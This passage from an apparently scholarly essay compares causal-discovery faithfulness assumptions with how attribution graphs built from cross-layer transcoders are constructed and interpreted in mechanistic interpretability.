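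The example of the man with the bomb shows this pattern. The dog bite and the explosion are independent whether or not one conditions on how the man presses the button. The birth control example shows it too if the researcher also measures the clotting chemical through which the pill raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill then affects thrombosis only through the chemical and through pregnancy. If these two effects cancel, the pill and thrombosis are independent both unconditionally and conditional on the chemical and pregnancy together. Pregnancy is in the second separating set but not the first.

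Zhang and Spirtes describe Conservative PC, a version of the PC algorithm that checks for such conflicts and marks the triple as ambiguous when it finds one. They report that in Joseph Ramsey's simulations it ran almost as fast as PC and made significantly fewer errors, even though causal faithfulness held in every simulated system. They attribute the improvement to how it handles near-violations, since the extra check also stops the algorithm from choosing a direction when the sample is too small to support one.

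The check does not help in the three-variable example with b = −1. After the algorithm deletes the edge between X and Y, it looks for every set that separates them. The empty set does, but Z does not, because their correlation given Z is −0.58. Conservative PC finds no conflict, so it makes Z a collider without warning.

### Why a triangle can hide a cancellation

These cases differ in whether X, Z and Y form a triangle, in which every pair shares an edge. Zhang and Spirtes define a third condition, triangle-faithfulness, that applies only to such triples. If Z is not a collider on the path X – Z – Y, then X and Y must be dependent given every set that excludes Z. If Z is a collider on that path, they must be dependent given every set that includes it.

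Their main theorem also uses a minimality condition, under which removing any arrow from the true graph would break the causal Markov condition. Given both conditions, every undetectable violation of causal faithfulness is also a violation of triangle-faithfulness. An undetectable violation therefore requires three variables that are all linked to each other, with at least two connections between a pair of them that offset each other. The example of the coins and the bell does not meet this requirement because the coins have no edge between them.

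The theorem suggests measuring an intermediate variable on one of the routes. This breaks up the triangle and makes an exact cancellation detectable, as measuring the clotting chemical did. Zhang and Spirtes argue that violations in a thermostat are detectable for the same reason if the data record the furnace and the temperature at each moment. The remedy works only if the investigator knows which variable to measure and can measure it fast enough, and the sea slugs' ion pumps suggest that measuring fast enough can be hard.

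### Preferring the graph with the fewest arrows

In *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations*, Forster, Raskutti and colleagues propose frugality, the principle that investigators should choose the DAG with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the causal Markov condition with the data. This principle does not mention dependence. A stricter version requires the sparsest graph to be unique up to Markov equivalence. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2022) note in *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* that even this version is strictly weaker than causal faithfulness.

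In a linear version of the four-variable birth control example, where the effects through the chemical and through pregnancy are equal and opposite, the PC algorithm wrongly makes pregnancy a collider between the pill and thrombosis. Frugality gives the right answer, because the true graph has four arrows and any graph that fits the data without being Markov equivalent to it needs at least five.

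Frugality gives the wrong answer in the three-variable example, where X → Z ← Y fits the data with two arrows but the true graph has three. No graph with one arrow fits, because Z is correlated with both X and Y. The chains and the fork with Z in the middle also have two arrows, but they imply that X and Y are independent given Z, which is false. Frugality therefore selects only the collider graph, and the more strongly an investigator prefers simple graphs, the more confident they will be in the wrong one. Transcoders are trained with a comparable preference, a penalty on active features.

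The four examples compare as follows:

| Example | Adjacency-faithfulness | Orientation-faithfulness | Triangle-faithfulness | Sparsest graph | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bite and bomb | holds | fails | holds | true graph, tied with a collider | yes |
| Pill, chemical, pregnancy, thrombosis | holds | fails | holds | true graph | yes |
| Two coins and a bell | fails | holds | holds | true graph, tied with two others | yes |
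| X, Z and Y with b = −1 | fails | holds, since no triple qualifies | fails | wrong graph | no |

Weaker assumptions do not recover the true graph in the last example either. Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues, in *SAT-Based Causal Discovery under Weaker Assumptions*, show that adjacency-faithfulness, frugality and the combination of triangle-faithfulness with minimality all become equivalent to causal faithfulness whenever some graph fits the data faithfully. A follow-up, *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (2019), calls such weakenings "conservative" and presents this as a virtue, because the investigator takes on less risk without giving up any conclusions. But the investigator also keeps the wrong conclusions. Data from the three-variable system are faithful to X → Z ← Y, so all these assumptions select that graph and rule out the true one.

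In the method that Ng and colleagues developed, the true edge can survive the first stage and disappear at the second. The first stage lists as candidate edges all pairs of variables that remain dependent given all the others. In the three-variable example, all three pairs qualify, including X and Y. The second stage searches the graphs built from these candidates for the sparsest one that fits the data, on the assumption that it is the true graph. With enough data, this search would discard the edge between X and Y.

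### Allowing weak edges and uncertain answers

λ-strong faithfulness has another cost, which is that it forbids weak edges everywhere in the graph. Wang (2023), in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*, considers this implausible, since researchers commonly assume that a variable has many weak causes that they can safely ignore. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, use a condition that tolerates such causes. It applies only within triangles, where it requires the correlation between two variables to be at least k times the strength of the edge between them. The relevant conditioning sets are the same as for triangle-faithfulness. A weak edge may leave a weak correlation, but a strong edge may not.

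This is enough for uniform consistency in a limited sense. The method may miss weak edges, and it sometimes returns "can't tell" instead of an effect estimate. It can also require a lot of computation, because the algorithm that Wang describes may have to test each pair of variables against every subset of the rest. With 30 variables, that is about 268 million subsets per pair.

Wang extends the condition beyond linear systems, but the condition must still exclude close cancellations between strong effects. With k = 0.1, the condition rules out b = −0.99, where an edge of strength 0.99 leaves a correlation of only 0.007. An investigator who sees that correlation in a sample of ordinary size cannot check whether the condition holds, because the data look the same as they would without the edge.

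## How an attribution graph is built and what it claims

Researchers calculate every arrow in an attribution graph from the weights of the replacement model. They therefore avoid the problems with small samples and weak dependence that arise in causal discovery, where investigators have to infer arrows from correlations. But they can't calculate whether the replacement model works in the same way as the original, so how much a reader can conclude from a graph depends on the choices Ameisen and colleagues made at each step of its construction.

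### The transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder has a separate set of features for each layer of the language model. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream that feeds the MLP in layer ℓ, and let y(ℓ) be that MLP's output. The transcoder computes its prediction ŷ(ℓ) in two steps:

- a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(Enc(ℓ) × x(ℓ))
- ŷ(ℓ) = Dec(1→ℓ) × a(1) + Dec(2→ℓ) × a(2) + … + Dec(ℓ→ℓ) × a(ℓ)

The encoder, Enc, computes each feature's preactivation, which measures how strongly the residual stream points in that feature's direction. JumpReLU keeps each preactivation that exceeds its feature's threshold and sets the rest to zero, giving the activations a(ℓ). The decoders, Dec, turn these activations into a predicted output. A feature in layer 3 has one decoder for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the last layer. A per-layer transcoder has only the final term of the sum.

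Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

- Reconstruction loss: ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over all layers
- Sparsity loss: λ × tanh(c × d × a), summed over all features, where a is the feature's activation, d is the combined length of its decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature adds about λ to the sparsity loss however active it is. The total is roughly λ times the number of active features. Neither loss depends on how the MLP computed its output, so training only pushes a transcoder to predict that output with few features.

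The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dropped the sparsity loss and instead kept a fixed total of the highest-scoring features per token across all 36 layers of the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. With 360 active features out of about 1.2 million, 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs remained unexplained. Some layers were much harder to reconstruct than others. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer.

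### The replacement model and its corrected version

The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, every layer after the first replaced one receives a residual stream altered by the transcoder's errors, so errors can compound. This helps explain why a transcoder with an error of only 11.5% matched the original model's top prediction on half of the test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher, because the test left out words that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence.

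The local replacement model corrects these errors for one prompt. Researchers build it in four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization factors and every MLP's output.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values.
4. At every layer and token position, add a constant error term equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

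The exact match with the original model follows layer by layer. In the first layer, the prediction plus the error term equals the original MLP output by definition. The second layer therefore receives the original residual stream, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every later layer, up to the final output.

The match does not depend on the quality of the transcoder. A transcoder with every weight set to zero would also match perfectly, because its error terms would equal the MLP outputs, so the match is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

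### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (the vectors with which the model starts), the active features at each token position, the error terms, and the likely next tokens. For an edge from a feature s to a later feature t:

- edge weight = activation of s × w(s→t)

The virtual weight w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of s's activation adds to t's preactivation. To compute it, researchers take each decoder vector that s writes before t's layer, carry it forward to t's position, and calculate its dot product with t's encoder vector. They then add up the results.

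Carrying a vector forward means following every linear path between the two places. At each layer, the vector can stay in the residual stream unchanged or pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the recorded attention weight. In a model with 10 heads per layer, three layers offer 11³ = 1,331 paths even if the vector stays at the same token position. An edge gives only the total across these paths, which can include positive and negative contributions. Paths that run through another feature don't count toward the edge, because they appear in the graph as several edges in a row.

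Because attention and normalization stay fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds, so each feature's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) obtains the same identity for a model that reads images. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image generators, where the incoming edges sum exactly to the preactivation minus a constant for biases and similar terms.

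This exactness holds only while the target feature stays above its threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.5 receives 1.0 from s, 0.8 from a token embedding and 0.4 from an error node. Its preactivation is 2.2, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 2.2. Without s, the preactivation would be 1.2 and the activation would be zero, a drop of 2.2 even though the edge weight is only 1.0. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note more generally that such an attribution takes the target's activity as given, and so does not establish that the source makes the target active. They also note that nobody has worked out how far a transcoder's approximation error could distort the attributions.

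In one of the original examples, the 18-layer model is given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". In the graph, features active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote each word's first letter, which lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The researchers grouped similar features by hand. For example, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered here was that the word starts with a D.

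### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers need a way to rank them. They take the absolute value of every edge weight (or set the negative ones to zero) and divide by the total going into the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, each row is a target and each column is a source. The strength of a path is the product of the entries along it. The powers A, A² and A³ contain the total strength of all paths with one, two and three edges, so the sum over paths of every length is:

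- B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The series ends because edges only run forward through the model. Each entry of B is the influence of one node on another. If the graph has several output tokens, researchers average a node's influence on them, weighted by each token's probability.

A graph with five nodes is enough to show the calculation. Feature F1 gets all of its input from a token embedding. Feature F2 gets 3 units from F1 and 1 from an error node. The output gets 6 units from F2, 2 from F1 and 2 from the error node. After normalization, F2's inputs are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output's are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The influences on the output are:

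- F2: 0.6
- F1: 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65
- Token embedding: 1 × 0.65 = 0.65
- Error node: 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence by default. It then ranks the remaining edges by their normalized weight times the influence of their target, and keeps the top edges that make up 98% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and the choice affects the size of the graph. For another acronym prompt, a 95% threshold kept 236 nodes and the default kept 55.

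### How much of the graph consists of features

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node. In the five-node graph, it is 0.65. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's direct inputs that comes from non-error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes. For F1, F2 and the output, the shares are 1, 0.75 and 0.8. With weights of 0.65, 0.6 and 1, the average is 0.84. The replacement score is lower because the influence lost to error nodes adds up over the steps back toward the prompt.

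The replacement scores of 0.61 for cross-layer and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders come from two pruned example graphs of a single prompt in the original work, though Shi and colleagues quote them as general results on unpruned graphs. The original work shows its averages in a chart, while later work reports averages as numbers. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) give approximate figures for two small models in *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training cross-layer transcoders.

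| Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | one pruned graph |
| 18-layer model | per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | the same prompt, pruned |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | four cross-layer variants | 0.58–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 | averages over 100 prompts (Zhuo and colleagues) |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | approximate results (Draye and colleagues) |

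The rows suggest that in an 8-billion-parameter model, around 40% of the influence on a typical output traces back to error nodes. They don't show which transcoder is best, because they differ in model, prompts, pruning and number of active features.

Outsiders can now check such figures. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of five organizations, describes two open libraries, Circuit Tracer and Attribute, and the website Neuronpedia, where users had already generated more than 7,000 graphs. Zhuo and colleagues have also released the weights of their transcoder.

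A higher replacement score does not always mean that the replacement model imitates the original more closely. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 transcoder to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, the KL divergence between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score, probably because it had more active features through which influence could flow.

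The scores also can't reveal a wrong mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that a graph made of all the model's own neurons would have a replacement score of 1, although it would be unreadable. A transcoder that predicted every MLP output perfectly from a lookup table would also score 1, because its error nodes would be zero.

### What the graph leaves out

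The largest omission from an attribution graph is why attention heads attend to particular positions. The graph includes the information that heads move between positions, but treats the attention pattern as fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the later one, but not that the model attended to it because it had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following "(B)", and omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

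Attention is harder to attribute because a head's score for two positions depends on both at once. Each contribution therefore belongs to a pair of features, one from each position, and a hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns in terms of these pairs and add the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from identified features and reports how much of each score those features leave unexplained.

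*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model so that most attention connections have no effect. In one example, this reduced the number of heads accounting for 80% of the attribution from more than forty to five. The resulting graph is simpler, but it describes the retrained model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at Anthropic for inspecting individual heads. None of this is standard practice yet. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in their library and name attention attribution as an important next step.

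Error nodes are visible gaps in the graph. They send effects forward but have no inputs, so causes can't be traced back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't identify what had triggered the model's refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important circuits in many cases.

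Larger transcoders leave less variance unexplained, but the gains are slow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving it would take about 76 times as many features, though they tested only a fourfold range.

Some researchers avoid reconstruction errors by using the model's own neurons as nodes. *ADAG* (2026) leaves the model's forward computation intact and changes only the backward pass that assigns credit. However, neurons are often harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker activations were noticeably less coherent.

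The graph omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the declining features are off, so the graph leaves out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found the declining features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". A researcher must already suspect that a feature is suppressed to choose a comparison that reveals it, and Lindsey and colleagues still list how to find such suppressive effects as an open question.

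### Three claims a reader takes from a graph

Lindsey and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph shows "Dallas" activating Texas features, which activate features that promote "Austin". Other paths go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". A reader could take three claims from this graph, each of which needs different evidence.

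The most modest claim is that the Texas features matter for the answer. Influence supports this within the local replacement model, but it ignores signs, so it does not distinguish a feature that promotes "Austin" from one that opposes it. The claim also assumes that the features belong to the language model and are not accidents of training the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders whose training differed only in the random starting point. Of roughly 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were nearly copies of single neurons. They studied single-layer transcoders, so cross-layer ones may be more or less stable.

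The claim that the effect travels from Dallas through Texas to Austin is stronger. Each edge on that path is exact in the local replacement model, but the original model might get from Dallas to Austin by different steps, which researchers can test only by perturbing the original. Because there are also direct paths, Texas could be a real intermediate step and still carry only part of the effect. The graph covers a single prompt, so it doesn't show that the model finds other capitals the same way. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", which record one run of a program rather than its general rule.

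The strongest claim is that the graph leaves out nothing important. Readers rely on it whenever they conclude from a missing path that one thing does not affect another, but the way the graph is built gives this claim the least support. When a graph shows no path between two features, one could still affect the other through an attention pattern, an error node, a suppressed feature or a node that pruning removed. Shi and colleagues cite the developers' own estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

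## Where the comparison with causal discovery holds and where it breaks

Concluding that no mechanism exists because an attribution graph has no path for it is much like deleting an edge in causal discovery after finding an independence. Few researchers have drawn this comparison. Lin and Liu (2026) come closest in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, when they write that "validation is not identification". A high test score shows that an explanation is consistent with a model's behavior, but not that the proposed mechanism produces that behavior. Lin and Liu audited ten papers that explain neural networks in causal terms and found none with a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Eight relied wholly or partly on a test score instead. A larger audit of 30 papers found no such section either, but its coders worked from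 titles and abstracts, which would rarely reveal one.

Lin and Liu want researchers to state their assumptions, as econometricians do, but they decline to adopt any particular theory of causation. Applying causal faithfulness to attribution graphs goes beyond their position.

### The argument for transfer

Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Investigators in causal discovery infer that an edge is absent from the absence of a dependence.
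2. This inference is sound only if direct causes always leave a dependence, as causal faithfulness guarantees.
3. Readers of attribution graphs infer that a mechanism is absent from a missing path, a negligible edge or an ablation that changes nothing.
4. A real mechanism can leave none of these traces, for example because another route offsets it.
5. Readers of attribution graphs therefore need a similar assumption, that real mechanisms leave visible effects.

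*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall that supports the fourth premise. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Mueller uses the case to show that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. The case is also an example of path cancellation, because the boulder both endangers the hiker and causes the ducking that saves them.

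Mueller also found a practical case in Pythia 70M, a small open language model. An earlier circuit for how the model continues a numbered list included only features with a measurable effect on the output. It contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but none of that feature's causes. When Mueller traced the causes of that feature instead of the output, upstream features appeared that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Their effects on the output may simply have been small, so the result doesn't show that the effects canceled. Attribution graphs should be less prone to this omission because they record the direct inputs to every active feature before pruning.

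To draw a conclusion from an attribution graph, a reader has to assume that effects will be visible on one prompt, in a replacement model or under one kind of ablation. This assumption is similar to causal faithfulness, except that causal faithfulness concerns independence across a population.

### From a good fit to the same mechanism

Readers make a second inference when they conclude from a replacement model's good fit that it uses the original model's mechanism. This inference requires identifiability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity as identifiable if the available evidence rules out other values for it. Causal faithfulness can't provide identifiability, because Markov-equivalent graphs can all satisfy it for the same data. Readers who make the second inference wrongly accept a false mechanism, rather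 than overlooking a real one as they would if the first were wrong.

Whether a mechanism is identifiable depends on which experiments are possible. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They also reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports.

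Choosing the explanation with the best score does not solve the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* includes a group of comparisons in which the worse circuit had the better standard score. In that group, choosing by score lowered performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

Olah gives a reason to think that transcoders can differ only to a limited degree from how the original model computes. They have to match the model's state at each layer, using a single nonlinear step each time. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. The constraint is looser for a cross-layer transcoder, because an early feature can contribute directly to a later layer's output and skip the steps in between.

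### The case against transfer

The causal faithfulness assumption matters in causal discovery because investigators can't see the causal graph. Boeken and colleagues note that someone who knows nothing about the graph can't test this assumption. A researcher with a copy of a language model, however, has all its equations. Geiger and colleagues argue that such a researcher can hold claims about the model's structure to the highest standard of experimental testing.

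In the three-variable example, where X affects Y both directly and through Z, such a researcher would read off b, the strength of the direct effect. Even an exact cancellation between the two paths would be obvious from the equations.

Near-violations would also matter much less. With b = −0.99, a statistician needs about 157,000 observations to detect the correlation between X and Y reliably. In a network, the same prompt produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. If two runs had the same noise values but X = 0 in one and X = 1 in the other, Y would be 0.01 higher in the second. If b were −1, Y would be the same in both runs, but holding Z fixed would reveal the direct effect.

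Theory supports this use of interventions. Canceling paths violate the interventional version of causal faithfulness from *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (2024). But *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* replaces it with a weaker condition, which requires a change only in those direct effects that an intervention can reach by a single route. The paper proves that interventions can then recover the whole graph despite cancellations, provided that investigators can fix enough variables at once and that no common cause is missing from the graph.

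This argument seems decisive for claims about a network's own components, because we can find out whether one neuron's output enters another neuron's equation without assuming causal faithfulness.

### What determinism does to the data

Determinism helps researchers who intervene on a network, but it causes serious trouble for those who only record activations over a dataset. Li, Dai and colleagues explain why in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, using the chain X → Y → Z, where X completely determines Y. Once X is known, Y is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. Y and Z are therefore independent given X, so the PC algorithm deletes the arrow between them even though Y causes Z.

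Nothing cancels in this example, and the measure-zero argument does not rule out such cases. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) points out that every probability attached to a deterministic variable is 0 or 1. These values have measure zero among all possible probabilities, but they are the only ones that occur in a deterministic system.

Every activation in a language model is a function of the prompt, so the problem affects the whole network. Consider again the hand-built network whose output neuron i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d. The input feeds four neurons, e, f, g and h, which feed i. Suppose that an investigator treats the input as one variable, records all 16 cases equally often and runs the PC algorithm with perfect tests:

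- Given the input, all five neurons are constant, so the algorithm deletes the edges from e, f, g and h to i.
- Given e, f, g and h, the output i is constant, so the algorithm also deletes the edge from the input to i.

The output ends up with no causes. Li and colleagues recommend searching for the sparsest graph that fits the data, which works if the true graph is the sparsest. Here the true graph has eight arrows, but a graph with only five, one from the input to each neuron, also satisfies the causal Markov condition. The search would select this second graph over the true one, and in it the input causes the output directly, as in a lookup table.

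Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, show that the difficulty is general. When some variables are functions of others, usually no graph satisfies both the causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness. In their example, Y is the average of a list of numbers X, and Z is Y plus noise. The list adds no information about Z once the average is known, and the average adds none once the list is known. Under the rules of d-separation, Z would then be independent of both, which is false. Features are functions of a network's activations, as the average is of the list, so a graph containing both features and activations would face this difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application of interest but do not develop it.

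*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) applies structure learning directly to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Medium to produce a causal graph. The study then tested whether interventions guided by the graph had larger downstream effects than random ones. The graph scored 5.65 on this measure, compared with 1.03 for a random baseline. This is evidence for the arrows in the graph, but it doesn't test whether features with no arrow between them really have no direct effect on each other. The graph includes only features, so it also leaves out the prompt, which is a common cause of all of them.

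Attribution graphs avoid these errors because researchers calculate the edges from weights instead of inferring them from activations. Interventions also avoid them. If a researcher sets e to 0 without changing the input, the input no longer determines e, so e's effect on i can appear.

### Learned variables and unexplained causes

The case against transfer is weaker for attribution graphs than for raw networks, because the nodes in attribution graphs are mostly features. The original model's equations contain neurons and residual streams, but no "Texas" feature. Researchers have to learn the features, and the training objective may not determine them uniquely. Joshi and colleagues show that reconstruction error alone does not. If an autoencoder reconstructs a layer perfectly, one can mix its features in any reversible way, undo the mixing in the decoder and get the same reconstruction. The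 sparsity penalty narrows the choice, but Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse solutions can score about equally well. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

The choice of features can determine whether a cancellation exists. Suppose that a later feature's input is U − V, and that U and V both equal 1 on some prompt. A graph with U and V as nodes shows two edges, +1 and −1, which cancel. A researcher could instead describe the same activations using S = U + V and D = U − V. Now D is 0 and S has no effect, so the graph has no edges to cancel. Both descriptions are exact. In causal discovery, by contrast, investigators usually take the variables as given, so whether two paths cancel is a fact about the system.

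When investigators must learn the variables, they need stronger assumptions. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) requires that an intervention visibly change its most immediate effects, and that the change remain visible after one adds any fixed linear combination of variables not downstream. Otherwise, a learned variable that mixes several true ones could hide the change.

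Error nodes create another gap because they act somewhat like unmeasured causes. Suppose a feature s has an activation of 1 and adds 2 units to a later feature t through an MLP, but the transcoder captures only 1.5 of them. On that prompt, the error node supplies the other 0.5. If a researcher turns s off, t loses 2 units in the original model but only 1.5 in the local replacement model, where the error term is constant. If the transcoder had missed the effect entirely, the graph would have no edge from s to t, and both units would appear to come from the error node. Frozen attention can hide effects in the same way, since turning off s might change where the original model attends.

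Error nodes are only partly like unmeasured causes. A researcher can measure an error node on every prompt and see how much of the output depends on it, but may not even know that an unmeasured common cause exists. The researcher still can't explain what determines the error, though. The proof about recovering graphs from interventions assumes that no common cause is missing, and a graph with error nodes doesn't clearly meet that condition. Fixing enough features at once is also impractical, because a thousand active features form about 166 million groups of three.

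Sampling error also returns when researchers generalize beyond one prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one standard method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behavior. Using more prompts would reduce chance variation, but researchers would still have to decide which prompts count as the same task.

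The argument for transfer therefore holds for only some claims. The claim that the original model never uses a Texas feature to get from Dallas to Austin concerns a learned variable whose causes and effects the graph only partly captures. Inferring that claim from a missing path requires assuming that real mechanisms leave visible effects.

### What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction offers a standard for judging such claims without assuming that effects never cancel. It specifies when a simple causal model is true of a more detailed one. Geiger and colleagues set three requirements for what they call a constructive abstraction:

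1. Each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables. The groups can't overlap, but some low-level variables may belong to no group.
2. For each group, a rule translates the low-level values into a value of the high-level variable.
3. Intervening on the detailed model and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model.

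The third requirement must hold for every intervention that the translation covers. In symbols, where L is the detailed model, H the simple one, I an intervention, τ the translation of values and ω the translation of interventions:

- τ(result of L under I) = result of H under ω(I)

The hand-built network meets this standard for a simple two-step model. In the model, P is 1 if a and b differ, Q is 1 if c and d differ, and the output is 1 only if both P and Q are 1. Neurons e and f correspond to P, with P = e + f, and neurons g and h correspond to Q. Suppose both pairs differ, and a researcher replaces the values of e and f with those from an input where a and b agree. The network's output becomes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, which matches the model's output when P is set to 0. The network and the model also agree for the other combinations of P and Q. The translation doesn't need to cover e = f =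 1, because no input produces it.

A lookup table with four units, one for each case where the answer is 1, fails the first requirement because its groups of neurons would overlap. Each unit would need one neuron from each pair, and each neuron would have to belong to two units.

Exact abstraction is too strict for most trained models, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. Researchers must choose how to measure the similarity of results, which interventions to test and how to combine the scores. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this approach to a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. They swapped internal values between prompts and counted how often a simple model predicted the network's new answer. The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and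 had added them all by layer 11. Between those layers, no simple model with a real intermediate step was fully accurate, although "add the first two, then the third" did better than the other orders.

One account, in which the network adds all three numbers at once with no intermediate step, was perfectly accurate at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues point out that an account with no internal structure is trivially accurate, and that richer accounts have more ways to be wrong. A high score is therefore informative only if the interventions could have refuted the account.

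Learning an abstraction from data can reintroduce the assumption of causal faithfulness. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) assumes that the detailed and simple models both satisfy faithfulness, and that no paths cancel in the model that combines them.

Attribution graphs are harder to fit into this framework than the hand-built network. Geiger and colleagues allow for concepts spread across many neurons by first applying a reversible change of coordinates, such as a rotation. A transcoder with many more features than the layer has dimensions is not a reversible change of coordinates, because most combinations of feature values don't correspond to any state of the original model. A researcher who changes a feature therefore has to decide what change to the original model would be equivalent.

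## What cancellation does to an attribution graph

When two paths cancel in causal discovery, the algorithm deletes a real edge. Attribution graphs can make the opposite error and keep nodes whose effects cancel out, because the usual node score ignores the sign of each effect. But cancellations that happen before scoring, inside a single edge or among the inputs to one feature, do hide real connections.

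### Two features that oppose each other

Suppose that feature A adds 5 to a token's logit, the score that a model gives each candidate token before converting the scores into probabilities. A also activates feature B, which subtracts 5. A token embedding supplies all of A's input, and A supplies all of B's. If both features have an activation of 1, the edges are:

- A → logit: +5
- A → B: +1
- B → logit: −5

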